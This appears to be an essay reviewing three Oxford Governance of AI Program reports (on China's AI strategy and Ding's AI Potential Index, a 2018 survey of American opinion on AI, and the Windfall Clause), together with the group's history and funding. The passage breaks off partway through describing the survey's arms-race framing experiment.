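# Three reports from Oxford's Governance of AI Program: China's AI strategy (2018), American public opinion (2019) and the Windfall Clause (2020)

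## The Oxford group behind the reports, 2017 to 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 for an initial three years, but it lasted nineteen. He brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study what FHI called big-picture questions for human civilization, such as the risk of extinction and the effects of future technologies. Artificial intelligence became one of its main subjects, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the topic to a wide audience.

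The Governance of AI Program, a small team inside FHI, published three reports on the politics and economics of AI. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, March 2018) is a study of China's AI strategy, with an index that compares Chinese and American capabilities. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, January 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, with experiments built into the questionnaire. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, January 2020) is a legal and economic proposal for AI firms to bind themselves in advance to donate part of any profits that reach a sizeable share of world output.

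### How the group began

Allan Dafoe, who led the team, came to AI from the study of war and peace. He was an assistant professor of political science at Yale and a research associate at FHI when he began giving talks about AI. *Governing the AI Revolution*, CISAC's notice for a talk at Stanford, bases its case for urgency on an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

According to GovAI's own history, a Global Politics of AI Research Group started at Yale in 2016 and the Governance of AI Program started at Oxford in 2017. Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018 as the successor to both. The Program and Centre names were both used for a while. The title page of Ding's March 2018 report names the Centre, but the Future of Humanity Institute credited it to the Program. The group now goes by GovAI.

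The group was small, with "almost a dozen" people in May 2018 by Dafoe's count in a podcast interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. GovAI's annual report for that year listed five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, some of them from Yale and ETH Zurich, so the dozen probably included people whose main post was elsewhere. Wiblin had the impression that very few people had been thinking about AI governance two years before. Dafoe put the field about two years behind AI safety, which was itself young. He described a doctoral student and a supervisor who met at a conference in Puerto Rico, neither having realized that the other was interested in AI safety.

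### What "AI governance" meant

In *AI Governance*, a research agenda, Dafoe (2018) defined the field as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to advanced AI. In his account, safety researchers work on how to build AI systems, while governance researchers work on the institutions around them and on whether the people who build and use AI have the incentives, time, training and support to do it well. In later slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) distinguished two senses of "governance". The descriptive sense covers whatever processes people use to make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. The normative sense refers to a good set of such processes, usually one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Ding and Zhang worked mainly on governance in the descriptive sense, and O'Keefe mainly in the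 normative sense.

The agenda opens with a scenario in which a leading AI lab comes to believe that a big push would give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion, engineering or perhaps AI research. Nobody in the scenario knows which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. Dafoe asked what the lab should do and what governments should have arranged beforehand. He called preparing for this scenario and the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI "the AI governance problem". He worried in particular about durable totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman systems with the wrong goals, and competition so fierce that everyone gives up what they value to keep pace.

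Dafoe's sense of urgency drew on a survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would outdo all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two. He warned against relying on these numbers, since the respondents were not forecasters and nobody had shown that their probabilities were well calibrated. He wrote openly for people who already gave priority to extreme risks, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Readers who do not share that priority can still use the three reports, which deal mostly with the more immediate subjects of industrial policy, public opinion and company law.

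### Where the three reports fit

Dafoe divided the field into the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance, and compared this to the division of work in building a city. The project needs people who know the price and strength of steel, people who understand what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might get in one another's way, and people who can draw up a master plan that these parties could agree on.

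The agenda is better read as a description of the group's thinking than as a list of assignments. Dafoe had a first draft in July 2017, but version 1.0 is dated August 2018, five months after Ding's report and two months after the polling firm YouGov carried out the survey. Still, each report answers a question he posed in the agenda.

Ding asked who is ahead in AI and what they intend. Dafoe asked how large an advantage China gets from its ability to steer a big economy, to collect and share citizens' data and to shut out foreign competitors. He also asked what the United States could do to "reinforce its lead", which presupposes an American lead. Ding's index had by then put China at about half the American level. Intentions mattered to Dafoe because he thought a belief could start an arms race on its own. If one government thinks that another regards AI as strategic, it has to plan for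 how the other will act on that view, whether or not the view is right. In the interview he gave the example of Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. News agencies and security analysts gave the remark great weight, though Putin had made it, apparently off the cuff, while giving schoolchildren feedback on their science projects. A patient reading of Chinese policy documents therefore had a practical use.

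Zhang and Dafoe studied what the public wants. The agenda cites earlier technologies to show why this matters, since public opinion stopped or slowed nuclear energy and genetically modified crops in some countries. Dafoe's best example is Sputnik, because the public reacted in a way the government did not want. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the launch in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration, which did not want a space race, tried to persuade Americans that the satellite was unimportant. Within months Congress was reorganizing technology policy, which led to the creation of the agency now known as DARPA. Dafoe concluded that researchers should survey opinion before such an event shifts it. He added that questions of domestic and mass politics matter less if artificial general intelligence arrives within ten years, which from 2018 means by 2028.

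The Windfall Clause addresses the question of who should gain from AI. Dafoe expected AI to widen inequality for several reasons. Digital products cost little to copy, so the best one tends to take the whole market, and AI enlarges the range of products that work this way. As machines replace labour, more income goes to the owners of capital, and fewer people own capital than can work for a wage. Governments might wish to tax the winners, but capital can move, and countries may undercut one another's tax rates to attract it. The agenda does not contain the Windfall Clause, but it does contain the reasoning behind its timing. Dafoe wanted people to settle long-term principles and mechanisms "while the stakes are relatively low", and promising away part of a fortune costs a firm little when it does not yet know whether it will earn one.

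### AI as a general-purpose technology

Much of this depends on the claim that AI is a *general-purpose technology*, economists' term for a rare class of inventions that can change most sectors of an economy. O'Keefe and colleagues give electricity, the computer and the internal combustion engine as examples.

Dafoe thought the qualities this label describes made AI harder to govern than nuclear technology, the usual comparison. He told Wiblin and Harris that nuclear energy was useful but never crucially useful, so the world could restrict it without giving up too much. Every firm and state has a strong reason to keep developing a technology that raises output in every sector. It is also harder to identify which parts of AI development to control. The American officials who planned for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War could identify the steps in the nuclear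 cycle that were dangerous in themselves and propose to control those sites. AI has few such steps, because a capable system built for one task can often do another. Ding, who wrote of AI's "omni-use" potential, concluded that private technology companies and startups lead innovation in China's AI sector more than they did in earlier state-led technology drives, because so many kinds of organization have a use for AI.

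Calling AI a general-purpose technology also implies that its effects will be gradual, which fits less well with the group's other concerns. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that if AI follows earlier technologies of this kind, productivity gains and disruption should build up slowly over a few decades. They designed the Windfall Clause for a different case, in which AI can replace human labour in most tasks and growth is faster than any on record. Electricity is therefore a poor guide to whether a single company could earn profits equal to one percent or more of world output, though it is a good guide to how widely AI may spread.

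### Authorship, review and money

FHI published all three itself as institute reports, not as journal articles. Much of the feedback came from a small group. Ding thanked Dafoe and Zhang for their comments, along with Carrick Flynn, Ben Garfinkel and Jade Leung, who later became coauthors of the Windfall Clause. Zhang and Dafoe thanked Ding, Flynn, Garfinkel, Leung and O'Keefe. Colleagues who know the subject well can give excellent comments, but they are less likely to question the premises of a research programme they share.

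Two of the projects also led to conference papers. Zhang and Dafoe presented part of the survey at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New York in February 2020. Their paper, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), covers how Americans rate thirteen governance challenges and how much they trust various institutions to handle AI. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues had by then condensed their proposal into a short preprint, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), and O'Keefe and colleagues also published a paper on it at AIES. Both conference papers are far shorter than the reports, so any scrutiny they received at the conference did not cover the rest of the reports' content.

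Most of the money was philanthropic. For 2018, GovAI thanked the Leverhulme Trust, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with ties to effective altruism, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. FHI as a whole had recently won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy. Ding's title page names no funder. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the survey. O'Keefe and colleagues list funding from Open Philanthropy, the European Research Council, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. O'Keefe, the lead author, also gives an OpenAI email address for correspondence.

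The OpenAI connection raises a possible conflict of interest, because OpenAI is the kind of firm that would be asked to sign the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend a voluntary promise that costs a company almost nothing unless its profits become enormous, and they argue that signing could improve its standing with employees, consumers and governments. An AI company has reason to like that conclusion, particularly if the alternative is a new tax. But they disclosed the funding, wrote that they were "thoroughly supportive of public solutions", and proposed terms that could cost a very successful signatory hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Those terms make it seem unlikely that the paper was written to serve its sponsor. The sponsor's interest could matter most in the comparison between the clause and taxation, so that part of the argument needs the closest reading.

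### Separation from Oxford and the end of FHI

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford told the group that he could not hold both appointments, and the group's status as an Oxford centre depended on his Oxford post. In its announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the group added that independence would mean less administrative work and that most of its members already worked elsewhere. Garfinkel became acting director and Dafoe president.

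The move revived the question of industry ties. One reader of the announcement objected that research on AI regulation can affect the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, and asked how a group co-led by a DeepMind employee could do such research freely. The reply was that work on regulation would continue, that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions, and that neither industry, policy nor academia should hold a majority on the board. GovAI later published a conflict-of-interest policy. These rules are sensible for individual decisions but do less to address how the group chooses which topics to study.

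According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) blamed a "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", as the Oxford Times reported, though he warned that his history would not be unbiased.

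Dafoe went to DeepMind and O'Keefe to OpenAI, two of the companies whose conduct the group had set out to study. Garfinkel was still leading GovAI in 2025. GovAI's alumni include staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, government officials, and researchers at policy institutes such as RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Ding started ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, which grew out of the same reading of Chinese sources as his report.

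## 2018: Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI strategy

Ding built his report largely on Chinese texts that few Western analysts had read. One was a 500-page book on AI strategy by a research institute under China's industry ministry and Tencent, one of the country's largest technology companies. He recalled in a McKinsey Global Institute podcast, *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, that he began by translating chapters and emailing them to colleagues. He also used published statistics on both countries and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. He was new to the subject, and later called the report a descriptive paper that answered his own basic questions.

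### The State Council plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Sixteen months earlier AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and two professors who advised on the plan called that match a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. The plan calls for China's AI industry to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also sets targets for the gross output of the "core" AI industry: RMB 150 billion (about $22.5 billion) by 2020, RMB 400 billion by 2025 and RMB 1 trillion by 2030. The targets for related industries are far larger, reaching RMB 10 trillion in 2030.

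To show how ambitious the 2020 target was, Ding compared it with an estimate by iiMedia, a Chinese market research firm, that the industry would produce about RMB 15 billion in 2017. On that estimate, the target meant tenfold growth in three years, though he warned that the State Council might have started from a different figure. Tenfold growth in three years is about 115% a year, but the later targets need only about 22% a year up to 2025 and 20% a year after that. Planners could have expected a boom and then a sudden slowdown, but it seems more likely that they started from a higher estimate than iiMedia's. If so, the first target required much less than tenfold growth.

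Checking the targets against later figures is difficult for a similar reason. The targets are for gross output, which includes sales to other industries and so differs from the "market size" given in some English translations. The line between core and related industries is also unclear. Ding's best guide was an earlier government plan that treated chips, sensors, basic research and computer vision as core, and put smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots in other categories. A later official total is a fair test only if it measures gross output and divides the industries in the same way. Otherwise, whether China meets a target could depend on how self-driving cars are classified.

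### Planning, control and safety

Ding set out to correct four common beliefs: that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that China's approach is top-down and monolithic, that China is winning an AI arms race, and that people in China hardly discuss AI safety or ethics.

Ding was right that China began planning for AI before the State Council issued its 2017 plan. A 2016 plan for strategic industries already listed AI sixth among 69 major tasks. In February 2017 the government added AI to its megaprojects, a group of heavily funded national research programmes, and the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council's plan. Many Western observers took the 2017 plan as a sign that they had to catch up with China. According to the summary of a podcast episode, *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (2020), Chinese strategists at the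 time thought China was behind, because the Obama administration had published three papers on AI in 2016.

Ding's evidence against the monolithic picture is more mixed. He found ministries competing for control. An earlier plan had put four agencies in charge of developing the AI industry, but the State Council gave the new implementation office to one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and did not mention the other three. The industry ministry then issued its own three-year action plan. The big private companies also had enough money to make their own plans. Alibaba alone had promised $15 billion for research and development, and its stock market listing had raised about 300 times as much as the listing of BGI, China's genomics giant.

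Yet Ding also reported considerable state control. The science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national platforms in self-driving cars, smart cities, medical imaging and speech. More than 35 technology companies had set up Communist Party committees, and officials were discussing 1% stakes that would come with board seats. Government guidance funds, which use public money to attract private investors, aimed to raise RMB 3.3 trillion in 2016, more than China's private venture funds raised that year. However, none of the 911 funds had yet successfully exited an investment. This evidence is consistent with many actors pursuing their own interests within limits that the party sets.

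Ding later thought he had paid too much attention to the central government. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), he said he would now look more at firms and localities. His later examples include Hefei, an inland city that built a cluster of speech recognition companies around iFlytek and a local university. Other scholars give the state a larger role. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) notes that some describe Chinese innovation as state-controlled, but prefers the term "managed pluralism".

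The rise of DeepSeek, whose R1 model appeared in January 2025, supports Ding's view of where innovation comes from. A quantitative hedge fund owns the company, and ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* describes the fund's money as coming without conditions. The state has had more control over what models may tell the public. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview, Ding expected draft rules on generative AI to be relaxed, except for the requirement that companies keep politically sensitive content off their services.

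The claim about safety and ethics had the least evidence behind it in 2018, and most of the numbers Ding gave count against it. Only one of the more than 150 people who attended the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI worked at a Chinese institution, as did only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. In support of the claim, Ding cited a chapter in the Tencent book that called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI, and a seminar at which Chinese legal scholars disagreed about how much to worry.

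But the numbers measure contact with Western organizations, and people can discuss a subject in Chinese without signing English letters. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) pointed to further discussion in a long essay on AI safety by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang and an article by Zhou Zhihua, who leads a major AI laboratory at Nanjing University. Zhou argued that even if strong AI is possible, researchers should stay away from it.

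It is unclear how much such writing affects what companies do. Ding told the Future of Life Institute that the AI principles Chinese bodies issued in 2019 had no force without enforcement and funding, and he thought the same of those from American firms. By 2023 he and a coauthor had reviewed about 20 Chinese language models. Roughly half came with a section on ethics or safety, mostly about bias and toxic content. Ding judged the Chinese debate on long-term risk to be shallower than the Western one.

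The Chinese government has since taken up the subject in its diplomacy. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe a campaign that included a visit by China's vice minister of science and technology to a United Nations meeting in May 2026. The Tencent book had recommended something like this in 2017, when it linked leadership on AI ethics to strategic advantage. Ding was right to draw attention to that passage, although a diplomatic campaign is poor evidence that Chinese systems are safer.

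### The AI Potential Index

Ding built the AI Potential Index (AIPI) to test the idea that China was winning. He divided AI development into four drivers and looked for measures of each country's share of the world total. He averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. A score of 100 would mean that a country had complete control of AI.

| Driver | Measures | China | United States |
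|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (2015); financing of FPGA makers (2017) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile users (2016) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at the AAAI conference (2015) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies (2017); investment (2012–2016); startup funding (2017) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| AIPI | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

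In hardware, for example, China had 4% of semiconductor production and 7.6% of the financing for makers of FPGAs, a niche type of chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture. The two figures average 5.8%.

China leads only on data. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, argued that data would matter more than anything else, so Ding worked out how much more it would have to matter for the two countries to draw level. He multiplied the data scores by a factor x, divided the other scores by x and set the two totals equal:

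20x + 48.5/x = 5.5x + 124.6/x

The solution is x ≈ 2.29. The weight of data is multiplied by x and the other weights are divided by x, so data must count x² times, or about 5.2 times, as much as each of the other drivers. Ding's "over four times" is correct but loose, and the exact figure makes his point slightly stronger.

The headline result, that China had about half of America's capabilities, is more sensitive to the choice of measures. Small changes to the index give the following results.

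| Version of the index | China's score as a share of the US score |
|---|---|
| As published | 53% |
| Commercial sector measured only by 2017 startup funding | 71% |
| Commercial sector without 2017 startup funding | 44% |
| Hardware without FPGA financing | 50% |
| No data driver | 39% |

Startup funding makes the most difference. Chinese startups received 48% of the world total in 2017, up from 11.3% the year before. The jump may show that China is catching up fast, or it may reflect a few very large deals. The investment figures for earlier years are little more reliable. Ding used an estimate that put China's share of the world's AI investment at 6.6%, but he also cited one of 33%, which would raise China's overall score to 58% of the American one. China scores below the United States with any of these figures, so the ranking is more reliable than the ratio between the two scores.

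The choice of proxies is a bigger weakness. The number of mobile users roughly reflects a country's population and is a poor measure of how useful their data is. Ding called this proxy "very raw" in 2019, since phone data is of little use for self-driving cars. He later argued that data always has to suit the application, and that simulation can replace some of it.

The comparison uses only two companies in each country, and FPGA financing is a poor measure of AI hardware because the best chips for training AI systems were graphics processors (GPUs). Ding knew this, and reported that four of the top ten American chipmakers specialized in GPUs and none of the top ten Chinese ones did. Measuring GPU production would have made China's hardware score even lower.

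Even a score of zero on hardware would have lowered China's total on the index only from 17 to 16, because a simple average lets a large number of mobile users offset a lack of chips. In practice, a developer needs some of every driver. The usual remedy is to multiply the drivers together, but here that makes the problem worse. It raises China to about 60% of the American score because it penalizes the United States for having few mobile users. The index needs a better measure of data, whichever formula it uses.

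### How readers used the report

Axios put the result of Ding's index in a headline, *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018), but did not mention that he had called the index a first-cut estimate. Vanian's Fortune article *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presented Ding as a counterpoint to the belief in an arms race.

Ding had a practical reason for opposing that belief. A leaked memo from the US National Security Council had used China's progress in AI to argue for centralizing the American 5G network, although the memo barely connected the two technologies. He also thought "arms race", a framing that Zhang and Dafoe tested on the American public, was a bad description of AI development. He saw AI as more like electricity than like missiles or warships, which countries can count.

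Policy analysts seem to have valued the translations at least as much as the index. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2019), Allen (2019) thanked Ding and others for translating Chinese documents into English. Allen also urged American policymakers to become as good at reading Chinese publications as Chinese officials were at reading American ones.

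Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, with data for 2025, gives the United States about 70 points and China 40. China's score is thus 57% of the American one, which is close to the ratio in Ding's index. Oxford Insights, which rates how ready governments are to use AI, ranked China only 23rd in 2024. These indices measure different things, and the similarity between Stanford's ratio and Ding's may well be a coincidence.

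Some later critics thought Western analysts had underrated China. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* is a post from the rationalist community, a movement concerned with careful reasoning and forecasting. It collects predictions about China by prominent members and complains that nobody had held them to account. Ding's forecasts deserve the same scrutiny, and the ones he made after 2018 have fared worse than those in the report.

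### From invention to diffusion

Ding soon gave up the single score. In 2019 he testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and compared the countries in three ways: by their scientific inputs and outputs, by layers of the industry from basic software up to applications, and by branches of AI. This let him show where China was ahead and where it was behind. For example, Chinese applicants published 900 facial recognition patents in 2017, against fewer than 150 filed in the United States. But the United States led by more than seven to one between 2003 and 2015 on military patents that mentioned "autonomous" or "unmanned". He concluded that China was not about to overtake the United States. Patent counts have problems too, but the testimony measures the two countries better than the index did.

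A bigger change came with Ding's work on how technology spreads, in which he distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce new advances, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the subject of GovAI's *Book Talk* (2024), argues that diffusion has decided which powers rose in past industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century, the United States invented relatively little but was very good at applying European chemistry and engineering. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists but struggled to get their work into its factories.

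By this measure, China looks much weaker than its laboratories suggest. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding told the Senate intelligence committee that China was far from being a science and technology superpower. He found that about 400 American universities had at least one researcher with a paper at a top AI conference, compared with about 100 in China, and used this as a rough count of the places that can train ordinary AI engineers. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding also blames regulation and a shortage of skills for China's weakness. He allows some exceptions, such as mobile payments, but they are mostly consumer products that had no established system to replace.

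The argument depends on AI spreading as cloud computing and industrial robots did. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may make that less likely. In 2023 Ding listed the lack of open-source methods among the obstacles for Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes China's approach as centred on cheap open-weight models and focused on deployment. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds Chinese developers competing on measures other than frontier performance. Both accounts agree with Ding that adoption matters, and they suggest that China has drawn the same conclusion. It is not yet clear whether Chinese firms will adopt AI faster than they adopted the cloud.

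Ding's critics also question his timescale. In May 2026 he attacked a paper by the AI company Anthropic that treated the next two years as decisive, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He argued that electricity took decades to change armies and factories, and he expects AI to take a decade or more to affect national power. A reader who admired the book objected that he had brushed aside the possibility of AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

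Ding had considered the reader's objection. He described an OpenAI team of three engineers who let AI write all the code for a product, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results. The example illustrates well how much organizations have to adjust, but it comes from one early experiment. The objection still stands because more capable AI agents might do some of the adjusting themselves, which past technologies could not.

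### China and the United States at the end of 2026

Ding's judgement on chips has held up best. In 2018 China's factories met less than 13% of its demand for integrated circuits, and Ding wrote that catching up in AI hardware might take a long time, "if it happens at all". American export controls then made the weakness worse. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how Washington chose chips as the chokepoint for slowing China down. Rhodium attributes China's constraints largely to the controls, and in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe an industry still working around a shortage of computing power, based on their visit to Shanghai's World AI Conference. Ding doubts that the controls are wise. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, he argues, the controls may give China time and reason to build a chip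 industry that no foreign government can cut off.

He did less well on models. In 2023 Ding put Chinese language models one and a half to two years behind, judging by how long Chinese laboratories took to match OpenAI's GPT-3. He gave good reasons for the lag. Chinese laboratories had to meet commercial targets, while OpenAI and DeepMind were free to experiment, and he had found no Chinese equivalent of the training with human feedback that led to ChatGPT. DeepSeek soon had the freedom he thought was missing, and then other Chinese laboratories did too. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, written after the release of R1, estimated a lag of three to six months. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) puts the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American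 open-weight model about six months behind them.

Raschka's figure compares benchmark scores of released models, and one side includes only models that anyone can download. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely available. If that happens, the open-weight gap will overstate how far behind China is.

A three-month lag is consistent with an index score of half, because the AIPI measures a country's share of inputs, and a country with fewer chips and researchers can stay close behind the leader if it copies well. Ding noted in 2018 that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms from anywhere. He was right that China was not winning, and it still isn't at the frontier, but it would be misleading to call Chinese models today "half as good". The State Council wanted China to lead the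 world in some fields of AI by 2025. China now leads in open-weight models, though the planners probably did not have that category in mind in 2017.

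## 2019: Zhang and Dafoe's survey of American opinion

Dafoe wanted a record of public opinion on AI before some event like Sputnik changed it. He and Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, made one by surveying Americans. Most earlier polls had dealt with a single topic such as automation, but Zhang and Dafoe asked about jobs, privacy, weapons, China, trust in institutions and machines that could outperform people at most work.

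### The sample and the questions

YouGov ran the survey online from 6 to 14 June 2018. It interviewed 2,387 members of its volunteer panel and kept 2,000, matched by sex, age, race and education to a sample of American adults from census data. It then weighted the answers to correct remaining imbalances, including in how people had voted in 2016. Matching and weighting make the sample resemble the country on those traits, but they can't correct for other differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which stops researchers from trying many analyses and reporting whichever gives a striking result. GovAI has since put the data and code on Harvard Dataverse, a public archive.

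Early in the survey, about 500 respondents saw the term "artificial intelligence" without a definition and picked which of ten products use it. Some 64% chose social robots and 63% chose virtual assistants such as Siri, but only 36% chose Google Search and 28% chose film and book recommendations. Many people would therefore have had robots in mind if asked for their opinion of AI without a definition. Before the opinion question, all respondents read that AI means computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence, along with five examples of its uses picked at random from a list of 14.

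The definition gave respondents a common subject, but its examples probably made them more favourable towards AI. They included translation, spam filters and the diagnosis of skin cancer, but not weapons. An earlier part of the questionnaire may have had the opposite effect, because it opened with possible global disasters, and 573 respondents had to rate harm from AI as one of them.

Random selection also shortened the other long lists. Each person rated five of 15 global risks, for example, and five of 13 governance challenges. The median respondent finished in 13 minutes, and a fair cross-section of respondents still rated each item. The results for each item are less precise, however, because most items received only 570 to 830 ratings. That gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so small differences between items may be noise.

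### Support for AI and for careful management

Asked about the development of AI, 41% supported it and 22% opposed it. Another 28% were neutral and 10% did not know.

| Group | Support | Comparison group | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 57% | High school education or less | 29% |
| Household income over $100,000 | 59% | Under $30,000 | 33% |
| Men | 47% | Women | 35% |
| Computer science or programming experience | 58% | No such experience | 31% |

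The survey defined "experience" loosely, counting anyone who had taken one college course in computer science. All four gaps remained when Zhang and Dafoe controlled for the other characteristics. They suggested that the less enthusiastic groups have more to fear from automation, citing an OECD analysis which found that women, low earners and people with little education hold the jobs most at risk. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

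A much larger majority, 82%, agreed that AI or robots require careful management. The question came from a 2017 European Union survey in which 88% agreed. The difference arises because more Americans answered "don't know" (12% against 5%). Among people who gave an opinion, about 93% agreed in both places. The statement is hard to disagree with, though, and "careful management" could mean anything from more testing by companies to a ban.

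Few people saw AI as an urgent danger. On average, respondents gave harmful consequences of AI a 45% chance of occurring within ten years, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of the 15 global risks. Natural disasters ranked highest, at 69%. Taken literally, the answers imply that about eight of the 15 would occur within a decade, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

### Thirteen governance challenges

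Respondents then judged how likely each governance challenge was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and how important it was for companies and governments to manage it. Zhang and Dafoe ranked the challenges by multiplying the two scores. The four highest-ranked challenges, both for the United States and for the world, were surveillance that violates civil liberties, fake and harmful content online, cyberattacks, and data privacy. News organizations were covering all four heavily at the time.

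The importance ratings hardly differed, ranging from 2.47 for critical failures of AI systems to 2.62 for data privacy on a scale from 0 to 3. Each challenge came with a short description of what might go wrong, and respondents did not have to choose between challenges, so they could easily rate them all as important. The likelihood ratings varied more, from 55% to 69% for the United States.

Respondents rated the most extreme challenge, critical failures, as the least important, even though its description included accidents that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. It scored slightly below "value alignment", for which the questionnaire's example was a system that physically harms its users. Zhang and Dafoe inferred that people gave less importance to challenges they thought less likely. If so, the low rating doesn't mean that people would be indifferent to a catastrophe.

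Older people worried more, with about 85% of those over 73 calling each issue very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. People with computer science or engineering degrees rated the issues less important than other people did. This surprised Zhang, who told the Future of Life Institute that news coverage had given the impression that concern about AI came mainly from people with a technical background.

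### Trust in those who build and manage AI

Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents how much confidence they had in organizations to develop AI in the public interest and, separately, to manage its development and use. The table shows the share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount."

| Organization | To develop AI | To manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | not asked |
| US military | 49% | not asked |
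| Technology companies in general | 44% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% |
| International research bodies such as CERN | 41% | 37% |
| Non-profits such as OpenAI | 40% | not asked |
| Google | 39% | 33% |
| Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group | not asked | 39% |
| United Nations | not asked | 29% |
| US civilian or federal government | 30% | 27% |
| Facebook | 19% | 21% |

The two most trusted groups appear only in the first column, so the survey can't show whether Americans would want generals or professors to oversee AI. Respondents trusted companies more than the government that would have to regulate them, among the organizations they could choose as managers. They had little trust in Facebook on both questions. The survey took place weeks after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data, but a smaller pilot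 in July 2017 had already found unusually low trust in the company. The OpenAI figure is out of date because respondents could read that OpenAI was a non-profit seeking to develop safe AI, and in March 2019 it announced a new structure to attract investors.

In their 2020 conference paper, Zhang and Dafoe tested whether trust predicts support for developing AI. Studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who trust the institutions behind a technology tend to accept it. Zhang and Dafoe found no such link for AI, whether people trusted companies, governments or international bodies. They had not registered this analysis in advance and called it exploratory. If the result holds, earning more trust may not gain a company or government much support for AI.

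### The arms-race experiment

To find out whether arguments about China change minds, Zhang and Dafoe divided the sample at random into four groups of about 500. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The control group read nothing more. The other groups each read one further message:

- **Nationalism:** the United States should invest to stay ahead, with a quotation from a leaked National Security Council memo.
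- **Risks of a race:** both countries might deploy military AI that they cannot control, with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** the same paragraph about military risks, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking on AI's dangers and its potential to benefit the world.

Respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this risked a fiercer race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. In the control group, 49% agreed with each statement.

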